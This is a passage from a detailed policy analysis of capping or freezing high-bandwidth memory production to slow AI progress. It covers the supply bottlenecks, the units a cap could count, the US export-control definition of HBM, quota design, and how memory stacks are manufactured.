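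- For packaging, it takes analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

Epoch estimates demand by working out how many accelerators each company sold, largely from revenue and average prices. It adds unsold stock for Nvidia and AMD, then multiplies the total by the amount of each input in an accelerator. It also allows for waste, since a failed packaging attempt destroys the logic dies and memory too.

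Many of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value from every range, calculates the shares and repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch then publishes the median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its online data explorer, gives slightly lower shares for 2025: about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of advanced logic. The logic shares differ mainly because the two analyses estimate world supply differently. Both 12% of the 3.2–3.5 million wafers in the first analysis and 10% of the 3.8 million in the second come to roughly 400,000 wafers.

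Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its estimates. It infers sales from revenue, which is especially uncertain when a company sells two generations of accelerator at once. Its figures for manufacturing waste come partly from media reports and its own estimates. It probably undercounts Google and Amazon, because their unfinished chips do not appear in their accounts. The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. The supply left over after subtracting the four companies' use is also hard to interpret, because it can include other companies' purchases, unused capacity and errors in the model.

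A high share does not prove that an input is scarce. AI companies would buy nearly all the HBM even in a glut, because almost nobody else wants it. Epoch's HBM total is also based on sales, so it cannot show whether production lines stood idle. The shares are better evidence of where AI companies could get more. In 2025 they could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but HBM had few other buyers to outbid.

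This difference between logic and memory is smaller than it looks, because AI companies can also outbid phone and PC makers for DRAM lines, which memory makers then convert to HBM. However, less of that capacity is left to win. 鲍 reports in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* that the chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, said HBM and AI servers would take about 70% of DRAM capacity in 2027.

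### How the tightest constraint has moved

Advanced packaging was the main constraint on AI chip production in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers still used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later, and the four designers' share fell to 83–86%.

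HBM became the tighter constraint during 2025. The four designers had taken about two-thirds of supply in 2024. Their share rose partly because newer accelerators carried more memory and partly because American export controls cut off most Chinese buyers. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to other uses, which probably included Chinese stockpiles. A small cap then might have reduced those stockpiles without reducing the number of American accelerators.

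Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025) reports that SK Hynix said in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023. This means buyers had ordered everything the company could make. It does not show that more HBM would have led to more accelerators, because packaging was the tightest constraint for part of that time.

By 2026 both memory and logic were scarce. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines make the logic dies for Rubin and Google's newest TPU. CNAS reports that these lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but near or above 100% from late 2025. TSMC reached the higher level partly by delaying maintenance. Its chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for advanced wafers was about three times what the company could produce.

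AI companies are also running out of other logic customers to outbid. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, estimated that AI would use roughly 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are much higher than Epoch's 10–12% partly because they leave out the 5-nanometre wafers, many of which go into other products.

Executives disagreed about which shortage was worse. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer said the bottleneck was memory, while a Broadcom executive said it was TSMC's capacity. A shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity also reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, according to CNAS.

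When memory and logic are about equally scarce, a cut in either one reduces output almost at once. Adding memory alone would raise output only a little, because logic would soon become the limit. This balance may not last. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that logic supply could meet demand in 2027, but the memory makers expect their shortage to last longer. If both are right, memory will again be the tighter constraint.

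### Power and data centres

Manufacturers can also make more accelerators than buyers are able to use. An accelerator needs a data centre with enough electricity and cooling, so the formula needs another step:

accelerators in use = min(accelerators delivered, accelerators that data centres can house and power)

If data centres had power for only 55,000 of the 80,000 accelerators in the earlier example, a cap that cut production to 60,000 would leave fewer in storage but would not reduce the number in use that month.

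CNAS finds that electricity for data centres was the most common constraint on AI expansion in 2024 and 2025, and that chips replaced it in 2026. The change happened at different times at different companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had moved from power to chips. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, so a power shortage can reduce chip production before any accelerators go into storage.

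Rental prices show that computing power was scarce, but not why. According to IFP, the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 at the end of 2025, even though newer chips were available. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s at that time. Companies with little spare electricity may have saved it for newer, faster chips. But Nvidia also hoped to sell H200s to China, so the unsold chips are weak evidence of an electricity shortage.

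Power may become less of a constraint in 2027. 董 reports that SK Hynix's finance chief expects the large cloud companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60% that year and their secured power capacity by more than 100%. SK Hynix benefits when investors expect strong demand, and some investors are doubtful. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported in October that the company's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because of fears about delays in data centre construction.

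A cap on HBM would therefore affect companies with empty, powered data centres first. Those still waiting for electricity might not notice for some time.

### Supply in late 2026

Memory makers have sold most of their output well in advance. On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were in effect sold out through 2029. That claim counts sales still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026) reports that the signed contracts cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix plans to keep the rest flexible so that it can respond to the market.

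Samsung said the next day that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 and that customers were still asking for more. It had signed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten others, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Micron's 2027 capacity is also fully allocated, according to industry sources that 鲍 cites.

Memory makers have extended their forecasts of the shortage. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to remain tight "even in 2027", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A year later, it expected demand for memory as a whole to exceed supply through 2030. Samsung is more cautious and expects the shortage to continue in 2028, based on the views of several market research firms.

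Prices are also rising. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected HBM prices to more than double in 2027, although Han attributes part of the increase to HBM4's higher production cost.

The size of the shortage is harder to judge. SK Hynix says customers have asked for more than twice the HBM it can supply. But buyers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need. CNAS describes how customers placed duplicate orders during the COVID-19 chip shortage, which led manufacturers to build too much capacity. SK Hynix now takes deposits to make sure planned purchases become real orders, so its signed contracts are better evidence of demand than its count of requests.

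All three makers are expanding, but at different speeds:

- SK Hynix expects its M15X factory in South Korea to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, which will increase HBM4 production. The first phase of its new site at Yongin should enter full operation in 2027, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).
- Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50% during 2026, to around 250,000 wafers a month. IFP calculated in March that this would add about 10% to the world's capacity.
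- Micron is planning two factories in Idaho and one in New York, but they will not produce chips for years, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

Money alone cannot speed up this expansion much. Epoch AI notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the expensive machines that print circuits on wafers. But the makers must first build clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips, and then install and test the equipment. They also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory. Newer HBM adds to the delay because it takes more work to make. Samsung says HBM4E and HBM5 need larger dies and more wiring steps than earlier generations.

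The makers also fear building too much capacity. More than 20 companies made significant amounts of memory in the 1990s, and repeated price crashes helped reduce them to three main producers. SK Hynix is putting up the shells of its new factories early but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The forecast of a shortage until 2030 therefore depends partly on how fast the makers decide to expand.

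### What a cap would add to the shortage

The market already rations HBM through prices and contracts. Because makers already produce as much as they can, a cap at the present level of production would restrict them only once they opened new factories or converted more ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. With M15X and Yongin both adding capacity, that would probably happen in 2027.

In an open market, a shortage tends to end because high prices give manufacturers the money and incentive to build factories, and the new supply eventually meets demand. A cap would leave prices high but stop manufacturers from making more HBM in response.

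The effect of a cap at present output would depend on how fast production would otherwise have grown. The table shows how much lower HBM output would be with a cap than without one, at two assumed growth rates. The lower rate is close to SK Hynix's growth forecast for the whole DRAM market in 2027, and the higher one matches Samsung's planned increase in HBM capacity in 2026.

| Growth without a cap | After one year | After two years | After three years |
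|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 20% lower | 36% lower | 49% lower |
| 50% a year | 33% lower | 56% lower | 70% lower |

The loss of accelerators could be smaller than the loss of HBM. Suppose all inputs are equally scarce at the start and, without the cap, HBM production would have grown by 50% in the first year but logic by only 25%. Accelerator production would then have grown by 25%, so the cap would make it 20% lower, compared with 33% for HBM.

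Packaging capacity, at least, seems likely to keep growing. Analysts' reports that Epoch uses put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026, an increase of about 43% between the midpoints. If HBM production stopped growing while packaging continued to grow at anything like that rate, packaging would soon no longer limit output.

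The delay before the cap took effect would give buyers time to redesign their products, but it would also let memory makers equip the new clean rooms for ordinary DRAM from the start instead of converting HBM lines later. A government that needed an immediate reduction in computing power would have to set the cap below current output.

The cap would also have little effect if demand for AI fell. If cloud companies cut their spending and HBM orders dropped by 30%, for example, a cap at the old level of production would not limit output until orders recovered. Until then, it would cost the memory makers almost nothing.

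## Setting a cap on volume: what to count and how low to go

To cap HBM below current output, governments would first have to decide how to measure output. They could count finished stacks, gigabytes, total bandwidth, or the wafers that go through the step that forms TSVs. The choice matters because makers can change the height, density and speed of their stacks, and would have good reason to improve whatever the cap did not count.

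Confusing dies with stacks also leads to large errors. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an article about American export controls, estimates that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of the packaged accelerators worked. The second figure is right only if the 7 million are whole stacks. If they are single dies, with eight to a stack, they would be enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

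### What makers could change under each unit

Micron's 12-layer HBM3E stack holds 36 gigabytes and delivers just over 1.2 terabytes per second. Its competitors' 8-layer stacks hold 24 gigabytes. According to Micron, HBM4 delivers over 2.8 terabytes per second. The table shows what three caps would allow, assuming that the 8-layer stack is as fast as the 12-layer one and that the HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes, as it does in Rubin.

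| Product | Cap of 1,000 stacks | Cap of 36,000 GB | Cap of 1,200 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, 8 layers | 24,000 GB, 1,200 TB/s | 36,000 GB, 1,800 TB/s | 24,000 GB, 1,200 TB/s |
| HBM3E, 12 layers | 36,000 GB, 1,200 TB/s | 36,000 GB, 1,200 TB/s | 36,000 GB, 1,200 TB/s |
| HBM4, 12 layers | 36,000 GB, 2,800 TB/s | 36,000 GB, 2,800 TB/s | 15,400 GB, 1,200 TB/s |

Stacks are the easiest unit to count, but a cap on them would control the least. A maker that switched from 8-layer HBM3E to 12-layer HBM4 would deliver 50% more capacity and 133% more bandwidth with the same number of stacks. A cap on stacks would also lead the SK Hynix customers who now want fewer layers to want as many as possible.

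A cap on gigabytes would remove the advantage of taller stacks but would not limit their speed. It would also favour shorter stacks, because bandwidth depends on a stack's connection to the processor, not its number of layers. Nvidia's B200 and B300 both have a memory bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second, but the B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory and the B300 has 288. A given number of gigabytes therefore provides 50% more bandwidth in B200s.

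Total bandwidth is the unit closest to what limits decode. Makers could respond to a bandwidth cap by adding memory layers, but they would gain little. Under the assumptions of the earlier Llama 3 70B example, a GPU with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth would produce about 1,890 tokens per second with the B200's memory capacity and 2,250 with the B300's, so 50% more memory would yield 19% more output.

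A bandwidth cap could be evaded because a stack can run at different speeds. The H200's six stacks of HBM3E deliver 4.8 terabytes per second in total, or 0.8 each, although Micron rates its HBM3E at 1.2 per stack. A maker could register its stacks at a low speed and let customers run them faster. To prevent this, regulators would have to count each stack at the highest speed at which it could pass the maker's tests.

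Wafers are harder to misstate. According to IFP, the same etching, grinding and deposition equipment forms the TSVs for HBM3E and HBM4, whatever the height of the finished stack. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. At the HBM3 density given earlier, 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, it could hold at most about 1,400 gigabytes, so a million gigabytes would take at least 700 wafers.

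Makers could get more from each wafer in several ways:

- They could pack in more data. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, DRAM density only doubled in the last decade, whereas it once grew about a hundredfold per decade. Doubling in ten years is about 7% a year, so a wafer cap would allow roughly 41% more capacity after five years.
- They could waste less. A stack works only if all its layers do. If each layer of a 12-layer stack had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, 78% of stacks would work. At 99%, 89% would work, and the same wafers would provide 13% more memory.
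- They could make faster HBM. HBM4 has more than twice the bandwidth of HBM3E per stack. Part of this gain would disappear if the newer dies were larger, because fewer would fit on a wafer.

A cap on total bandwidth combined with a limit on TSV wafers would probably be the hardest to game. The bandwidth cap would stop makers from getting around the wafer limit by making faster memory. The wafer limit would restrict capacity and give inspectors a physical quantity to compare with the speeds makers declare.

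### What a million gigabytes buys

As accelerators hold more memory each, a fixed amount of memory equips fewer of them. One million gigabytes is enough for about 7,090 H200s or 3,470 B300s. In 2025 Nvidia planned to put 1,024 gigabytes in a later product, Rubin Ultra, so the same amount would equip about 980 of those.

There would be fewer accelerators, but they could do more work in total. The table below is calculated from published specifications. Its last column gives 8-bit arithmetic in quintillions (10¹⁸) of operations per second.

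| Accelerator | Memory in each | Number equipped | Total bandwidth | Total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 7,090 | 34,000 TB/s | 14 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 5,210 | 41,700 TB/s | 23 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 3,470 | 66,700 TB/s | 61 |

Under a fixed cap on gigabytes, switching from H200s to Rubins would halve the number of accelerators but nearly double their total bandwidth and more than quadruple their total arithmetic throughput. The cap would therefore restrain pretraining much less than one would expect from the number of accelerators.

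Nvidia's H200s for China are a real example of this trade, and IFP has compared them with the B200s they could displace. An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its memory could instead equip three-quarters of a B200, enough for 3,375 trillion. If the supply of HBM3E is fixed, American customers therefore lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains. The loss is close to twice China's gain if the memory would otherwise go into AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 times if it would go into Microsoft's Maia 200. These comparisons are approximate because the companies do not all use the same 8-bit number format.

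The choice of unit would change how many of one chip must be given up to make another. An H200 uses up three-quarters as much of the cap as a Rubin if the cap is set in stacks, about half as much if it is set in gigabytes, and a quarter as much if it is set in bandwidth. Rubin provides 6.6 times as much arithmetic per stack as the H200, 4.3 times as much per gigabyte and 2.2 times as much per unit of bandwidth. A designer would prefer Rubin under any of these caps, but would gain least by switching to it under a cap on bandwidth.

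### The American definition of HBM

A treaty would also need to define HBM, and American export law already contains a definition. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule covers memory that passes this test:

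bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres > 2

The area is measured on the stack or, if the stack is inside a package, on the package. BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Ordinary memory falls far below it. A DDR5 module that delivers 51.2 gigabytes per second would have to fit into less than 26 square millimetres to exceed it.

Two features of the definition would suit a treaty. BIS chose bandwidth per unit of area instead of bandwidth alone, so that designers could not escape the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The definition also covers DRAM that does not follow the published HBM standards, so makers could not avoid it just by changing a product's design and name.

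The rule on packages would be a weakness, because a stack of HBM3E with a bandwidth of 1,200 gigabytes per second falls below the threshold if its package is larger than 600 square millimetres. A maker could seal a single stack in a package 25 millimetres square, which would score 1.92, and sell it as something other than HBM. A treaty should use the area of the bare stack in every case.

The definition also excludes HBM packaged with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing. This makes sense in export law, because other American rules cover finished accelerators. However, AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies exploited the exclusion in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. The exclusion would weaken a production cap even more, because a company that made both memory and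 logic could join them in its own factory and report no HBM. Regulators would have to count each stack when the maker finished it, before packaging it with a logic chip.

Small drafting errors can matter too. The same rule has a separate test for advanced DRAM, which BIS uses to control chipmaking equipment. The threshold is 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, but the note on calculating density specifies gigabytes, which are eight times as large. In March 2026, IFP gave a different version of the test, with a density threshold of 0.20 gigabits and a new criterion of more than 3,000 TSVs per die. The TSV criterion would be useful in a treaty because inspectors could apply it to a die before it is stacked. The HBM2 die mentioned earlier, with more than 5,000 TSVs, would meet it.

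A treaty could borrow from both tests and define HBM as any stack of memory dies whose bandwidth, at the highest speed it can sustain, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack itself. The definition would apply whether or not the stack shares a package with other chips. The treaty could also treat any memory die with more than 3,000 TSVs as intended for HBM unless the maker showed otherwise. Using "memory dies" instead of "DRAM dies" would cover stacks of other kinds of memory, which the American text does not clearly include. The treaty would also need a simple way to amend the numbers as the technology changed.

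### Yearly production and the installed total

A production cap limits how much memory manufacturers add each year, but AI companies can keep using all the memory they already have. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that the total was growing 4.1-fold a year.

Epoch AI reached this estimate by multiplying the number of chips of each model shipped each quarter by that model's bandwidth. The hardest part was separating Nvidia's H100s from its H200s, which the company reports together. Epoch AI used six pieces of public evidence to fit a curve for the switch from H100s to H200s. When it varied its assumptions about which versions of each chip had sold, it got totals of 68–75 million terabytes per second and growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold. The estimate covers the five largest chip designers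 and counts chips shipped, some of which may not be in use.

If the total grew 4.1-fold in a year, it began the year at 1/4.1, or 24%, of its final size. The other 76%, about 53 million terabytes per second, was new. The general formulas are:

share of the total added in the last year = 1 − 1/g

growth in year n of a cap = c(1 − 1/g) ÷ [1 + (n − 1)c(1 − 1/g)]

Here g is the yearly growth factor before the cap, and c is the cap as a fraction of the last year's additions. The table applies these formulas with g = 4.1 and ignores retired chips.

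| Installed bandwidth, million TB/s | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, same growth rate | 70 | 287 | 1,177 | 4,824 |
| Cap at last year's additions | 70 | 123 (+76%) | 176 (+43%) | 229 (+30%) |
| Cap at half of last year's additions | 70 | 96 (+38%) | 123 (+27%) | 149 (+22%) |

Even the half-sized cap would let the total more than double in three years, but that would be much slower than growth of 310% a year.

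The figures in the row with no cap are probably too high, because makers are unlikely to keep up growth of 4.1-fold for three more years. Samsung plans to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50% in 2026, a large expansion by industry standards, but most of the remaining growth would have to come from faster stacks. Epoch AI found that growth in the computing power of new chips had already slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

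In November 2026, Epoch AI's research page *AI chips* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold. With 2.6 in the formula, a cap at the last year's additions would allow growth of 62% in the first year and 38% in the second. This is slightly slower than in the table, but the cap would also prevent much less growth, because the total would grow by 160% without a cap rather than 310%.

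Retirements would make little difference at first because most of the chips are new. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Each has about 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so together they account for only 2% of the 70 million terabytes per second.

If production stays constant and every chip lasts the same number of years, retirements eventually match production, and the installed total levels off at yearly production multiplied by chip lifetime. With a five-year lifetime, a cap of 53 million terabytes per second a year would limit the total to about 265 million, nearly four times the March 2026 total. Half that cap would limit it to about 132 million. However, chips may last longer when new ones are scarce. According to IFP, Google executives told investors that even eight-year-old TPUs were in full use. An eight-year lifetime would raise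 the higher limit to about 423 million.

A government could also choose an acceptable growth rate and set the yearly cap at that rate multiplied by the installed total. With 70 million terabytes per second installed, 20% growth would mean a cap of 14 million, about a quarter of the previous year's additions. That is enough for about 729,000 Rubins if no other accelerator used any HBM. At its December 2026 rate, Nvidia would ship about 864,000 Rubins a year.

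Delaying a cap would make it less restrictive. If the total kept growing 4.1-fold a year, a government that waited one year before freezing production would allow 217 million terabytes per second of bandwidth to be added each year instead of 53 million. Even if it then halved the cap, annual additions would be about twice as large as under the earlier freeze.

### How much time a cap might buy

The AI Futures Model, a mathematical model that forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, provides a rough estimate of how computing power affects the pace of AI. In early 2026, a forecaster who works on the model described in an online forum comment the results of changing its inputs so that the computing power available for experiments and training stopped growing on a chosen date. The main milestone was an automated coder, an AI system that could take over the programming work at an AI company.

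| When computing power stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, but stopping it in 2029 delays it by only about one. By 2029, companies would have two more years of new chips, and much of the research would be complete. Stopping in 2029 still triples the time between the automated coder and superintelligence.

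These results depend on several assumptions:

- The computing power used for experiments is growing about threefold a year, and the human research workforce about twofold. If no very advanced AI arrives first, these rates slow to about 2 and 1.5 by 2030.
- Ten times as much computing power for experiments raises total research effort by a factor of 2.5. The forecaster based this figure on interviews and surveys.
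- A hundred times as much human coding labour raises research effort by a factor of only 2. The forecaster used 3 in a simplified calculation, to allow for other kinds of research work.

On these figures, experiments account for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If computing power stopped growing, research effort would grow at about 30% of its former rate, and software progress would gradually slow in proportion.

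A volume cap would have a weaker effect than either stop, because it would slow growth without ending it. In the model, tripling the computing power for experiments raises research effort by about 55%. If this computing power grew in line with installed bandwidth, a cap at last year's additions would still let research effort rise by about 25% in the first year and 15% in the second. A cap half that size would let it rise by about 14% and then 10%. Companies could delay the effect further by shifting chips from customers to research. HBM is also an imperfect proxy for the computing power in the model, because most pretraining depends more on arithmetic than on memory.

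The forecasts are uncertain because they come from one person's settings in an unreleased version of the model, and the default date of 2030 may have moved since. Another participant in the discussion thought existing chips were already enough to build AI far beyond human ability in many areas, and expected even a complete halt in chip production to multiply the time remaining by only 1.3 to 3. It is also almost too late to achieve the nine-year delay, since 2027 is weeks away and governments have not begun to negotiate a cap.

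### Dividing the quota

The United States already has one quota on AI hardware. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for companies to sell H200s and similar chips to China. A company may send China at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS measures this volume in processing power, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

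The quota shows how hard it can be to establish a starting figure. IFP estimated that Nvidia could export about 787,500 H200s and AMD about 29,600 MI325Xs, but neither company publishes sales in enough detail to check this, and IFP thought the combined limit could be as high as one million. The quota also rises whenever American sales rise, so it does not limit the total. To cap HBM, governments would need a fixed amount, based on production records that the makers had to disclose.

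The simplest way to divide the cap among makers would be by past share, but the quotas would depend heavily on the period chosen. Samsung's share of HBM revenue more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so its quota would be more than twice as large if it were based on the end of that year rather than the start. Revenue is a poor guide to volume, because makers charge different prices for different versions of HBM. The period would have to end before governments announced the rule, or each maker would raise output to earn a larger quota.

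Quotas based on past production would leave little or nothing for new producers. AI Frontiers reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of HBM wafer production, so China's quota would be tiny. China would have little reason to accept that, given how much it has invested in making its own memory. But a larger share for China would have to come from South Korean and American companies, unless governments raised the overall cap.

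Governments could instead auction the quota each year or let makers trade it. Without changing the total allowed, trading would move production to whichever company could earn the most from each unit. An auction would also give governments some of the extra profit from scarcity, which makers would keep if they received their quotas free. Either method might let one company buy most of the quota and push out its rivals, unless governments limited the share any one company could hold.

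A quota on memory makers would not determine which buyers got less memory. Nvidia, as the largest customer, could probably outbid smaller chip designers. IFP notes that AI companies that use several kinds of chip could cope with a shortage of one kind more easily than xAI, which relies almost entirely on Nvidia.

### Changing the quota over time

The starting level of a cap can matter more than whether the cap rises or falls each year. If no chips are retired, a cap that begins at 53 million terabytes per second a year and falls by 20% each year would let the installed total reach about 199 million after three years and level off at about 335 million. Under the same assumption, a cap that begins at 14 million and rises by 20% a year would let the total grow by 20% a year, to 121 million after three years. The total would be smaller under the rising cap than under the falling one for seven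 years.

Memory makers might find a rising schedule easier to accept because they could plan new factories around it. A falling schedule would leave them with equipment to convert to ordinary DRAM, although it would give chip designers time to adapt. Either way, governments could set the caps several years ahead and review them if the pace of AI progress changed.

They should not leave a long gap between announcing the first cap and enforcing it. The American export rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December. Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks that month, according to AI Frontiers. That is about a year's supply for Rubin at the December 2026 rate. Before a production cap took effect, makers could similarly run their lines as hard as possible and store the output.

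Makers would also want to carry unused quota into the next year. A small allowance, perhaps 5%, would cover a factory accident or a product that failed a customer's tests. Unlimited carry-over would weaken the cap after a slump. If orders stayed 30% below the quota for two years, makers would save 60% of a year's quota and could produce 160% of the annual quota in the third. They would need carry-over less if they could keep producing within each year's quota and store the unsold stacks until demand returned, although old stacks might not fit new accelerators.

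Borrowing from future quotas would be riskier. The extra accelerators would be running a year early, and a country that then left the agreement would never have to make the later cuts. An annual quota already allows some early production, because a maker could use most of it in the first few months. Quarterly limits would reduce the problem, but they would have to allow for normal variation in output, since a wafer takes months to become a finished stack.

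## Freezing the generations of stacked memory

A generation freeze would remove the main weakness of a cap on the number of stacks, which is that makers could offset the cap by making each stack faster. To specify a freeze, governments would have to know how makers improve a stack and which improvements matter for AI.

### How makers build a stack

Patel and colleagues explain that makers begin with DRAM wafers, etch narrow holes into them and fill the holes with metal to form the TSVs. They attach each DRAM wafer to a carrier wafer for support, grind the DRAM wafer thin from the back, and etch it again to expose the ends of the TSVs. They then add tiny solder bumps to both faces. The top die of a stack has nothing above it, so it needs no TSVs and has bumps on only one face. Makers leave it thicker so that it survives later handling.

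The TSVs are about 40 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) apart, so the machines that join the dies must place each one to within a few microns or less. Two methods are in use, and makers are developing another:

- **Mass reflow.** SK Hynix places all the dies of a stack on top of one another, heats them once so that all the solder joints form together, and fills the gaps with a moulding compound.
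- **Thermocompression.** Samsung and Micron press each die into place with heat and force, one layer at a time, with a film between the layers. The pressure holds the dies steady but can damage the bumps, and the process is slower.
- **Hybrid bonding.** Makers would join the copper on one die directly to the copper on the next, with no bumps. The dies would lie flat against each other, so more would fit into the same height. Patel and colleagues note that good yields are hard to reach even with two dies.

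Taller stacks fail more often, since every bond has to work:

share of stacks that work = (share of bonds that work)^(number of bonds)

A 12-layer stack has 12 bonds, because the lowest DRAM die also has to join the base die. If 99% of bonds work, the yield is 92% for 8-layer stacks, 89% for 12-layer stacks and 85% for 16-layer stacks. Patel and colleagues give 87% for 12 layers, but 0.99 to the power of 12 is 0.886. If only 97% of bonds work, the yields fall to 78%, 69% and 61%.

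Going from 12 layers to 16 therefore takes about 4% more DRAM per working gigabyte at the higher bond yield and 13% more at the lower one. The real increase is larger, because slight tilts that are harmless in a short stack can add up to a fault in a tall one.

### From HBM3E to HBM5

The table combines published specifications with makers' announcements. Its bandwidth figures follow from the number of wires and the speed of each wire (pin speed).

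| Generation | Layers | Gigabytes per stack | Gigabits per second per wire | Wires | Terabytes per second per stack | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 8–12 | 24–36 | 9.2–9.8 | 1,024 | 1.2–1.25 | In production |
| HBM4, as in the standard | 4–16 | Up to 64 | Up to 8 | 2,048 | Up to 2.0 | Published April 2025 |
| HBM4, as sold or in testing | 12–16 | 36–48 | 8–11.7 | 2,048 | 2.0–3.0 | 12 layers in mass production, 16 in customer tests |
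| HBM4E samples | 12 | 48 | Up to 16 | 2,048 | Up to 4.1 | With customers since June 2026 |
| HBM5 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly 4,096 | 4–8 | In development, expected 2028–29 |

Siemens (2026) gives the HBM3E figures, and Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost* gives those for the HBM4 standard. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) gives the speeds of actual HBM4. Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026) reports SK Hynix's HBM4E samples.

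Published forecasts for HBM5 seem to contradict the HBM4E figures. Samsung wants HBM5 to perform twice as well as HBM4E, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* equates this with about 4 terabytes per second per stack. But Mujtaba (2026) reports in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* that SK Hynix's HBM4E samples already reach 4 terabytes per second.

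The likely explanation is that the forecast starts from a standard speed and the samples run much faster. With 4,096 wires, HBM5 would deliver about 4 terabytes per second at the HBM4 standard's 8 gigabits per second per wire, and about 8 terabytes per second at the speed of the HBM4E samples.

The speed of HBM4 varies in the same way. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia asked for more than 11 gigabits per second per wire, and the three makers had to change their designs, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026). Nvidia has since relaxed the requirement, as Schilling reported in *Für Vera Rubin*. Rubin's current bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second is equivalent to 2.4 terabytes per second per stack, or about 9.4 gigabits per second per wire. The fastest HBM4 that Siemens lists delivers 3.3 terabytes per second, over 60% more than the standard. A treaty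 that banned only "anything newer than HBM4" would still allow these faster versions, so it would have to include a numerical speed limit.

### Height and heat

Memory makers already face a physical limit on stack height. At the Hot Chips chip-design conference in August 2026, SK Hynix's Jaesik Lee explained why a stack can be at most 775 microns tall. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* reports that manufacturers grind down the logic die and the memory stacks to expose bare silicon before they attach a cooling plate. Logic wafers are 775 microns thick, so a taller stack would stick up beside the processor.

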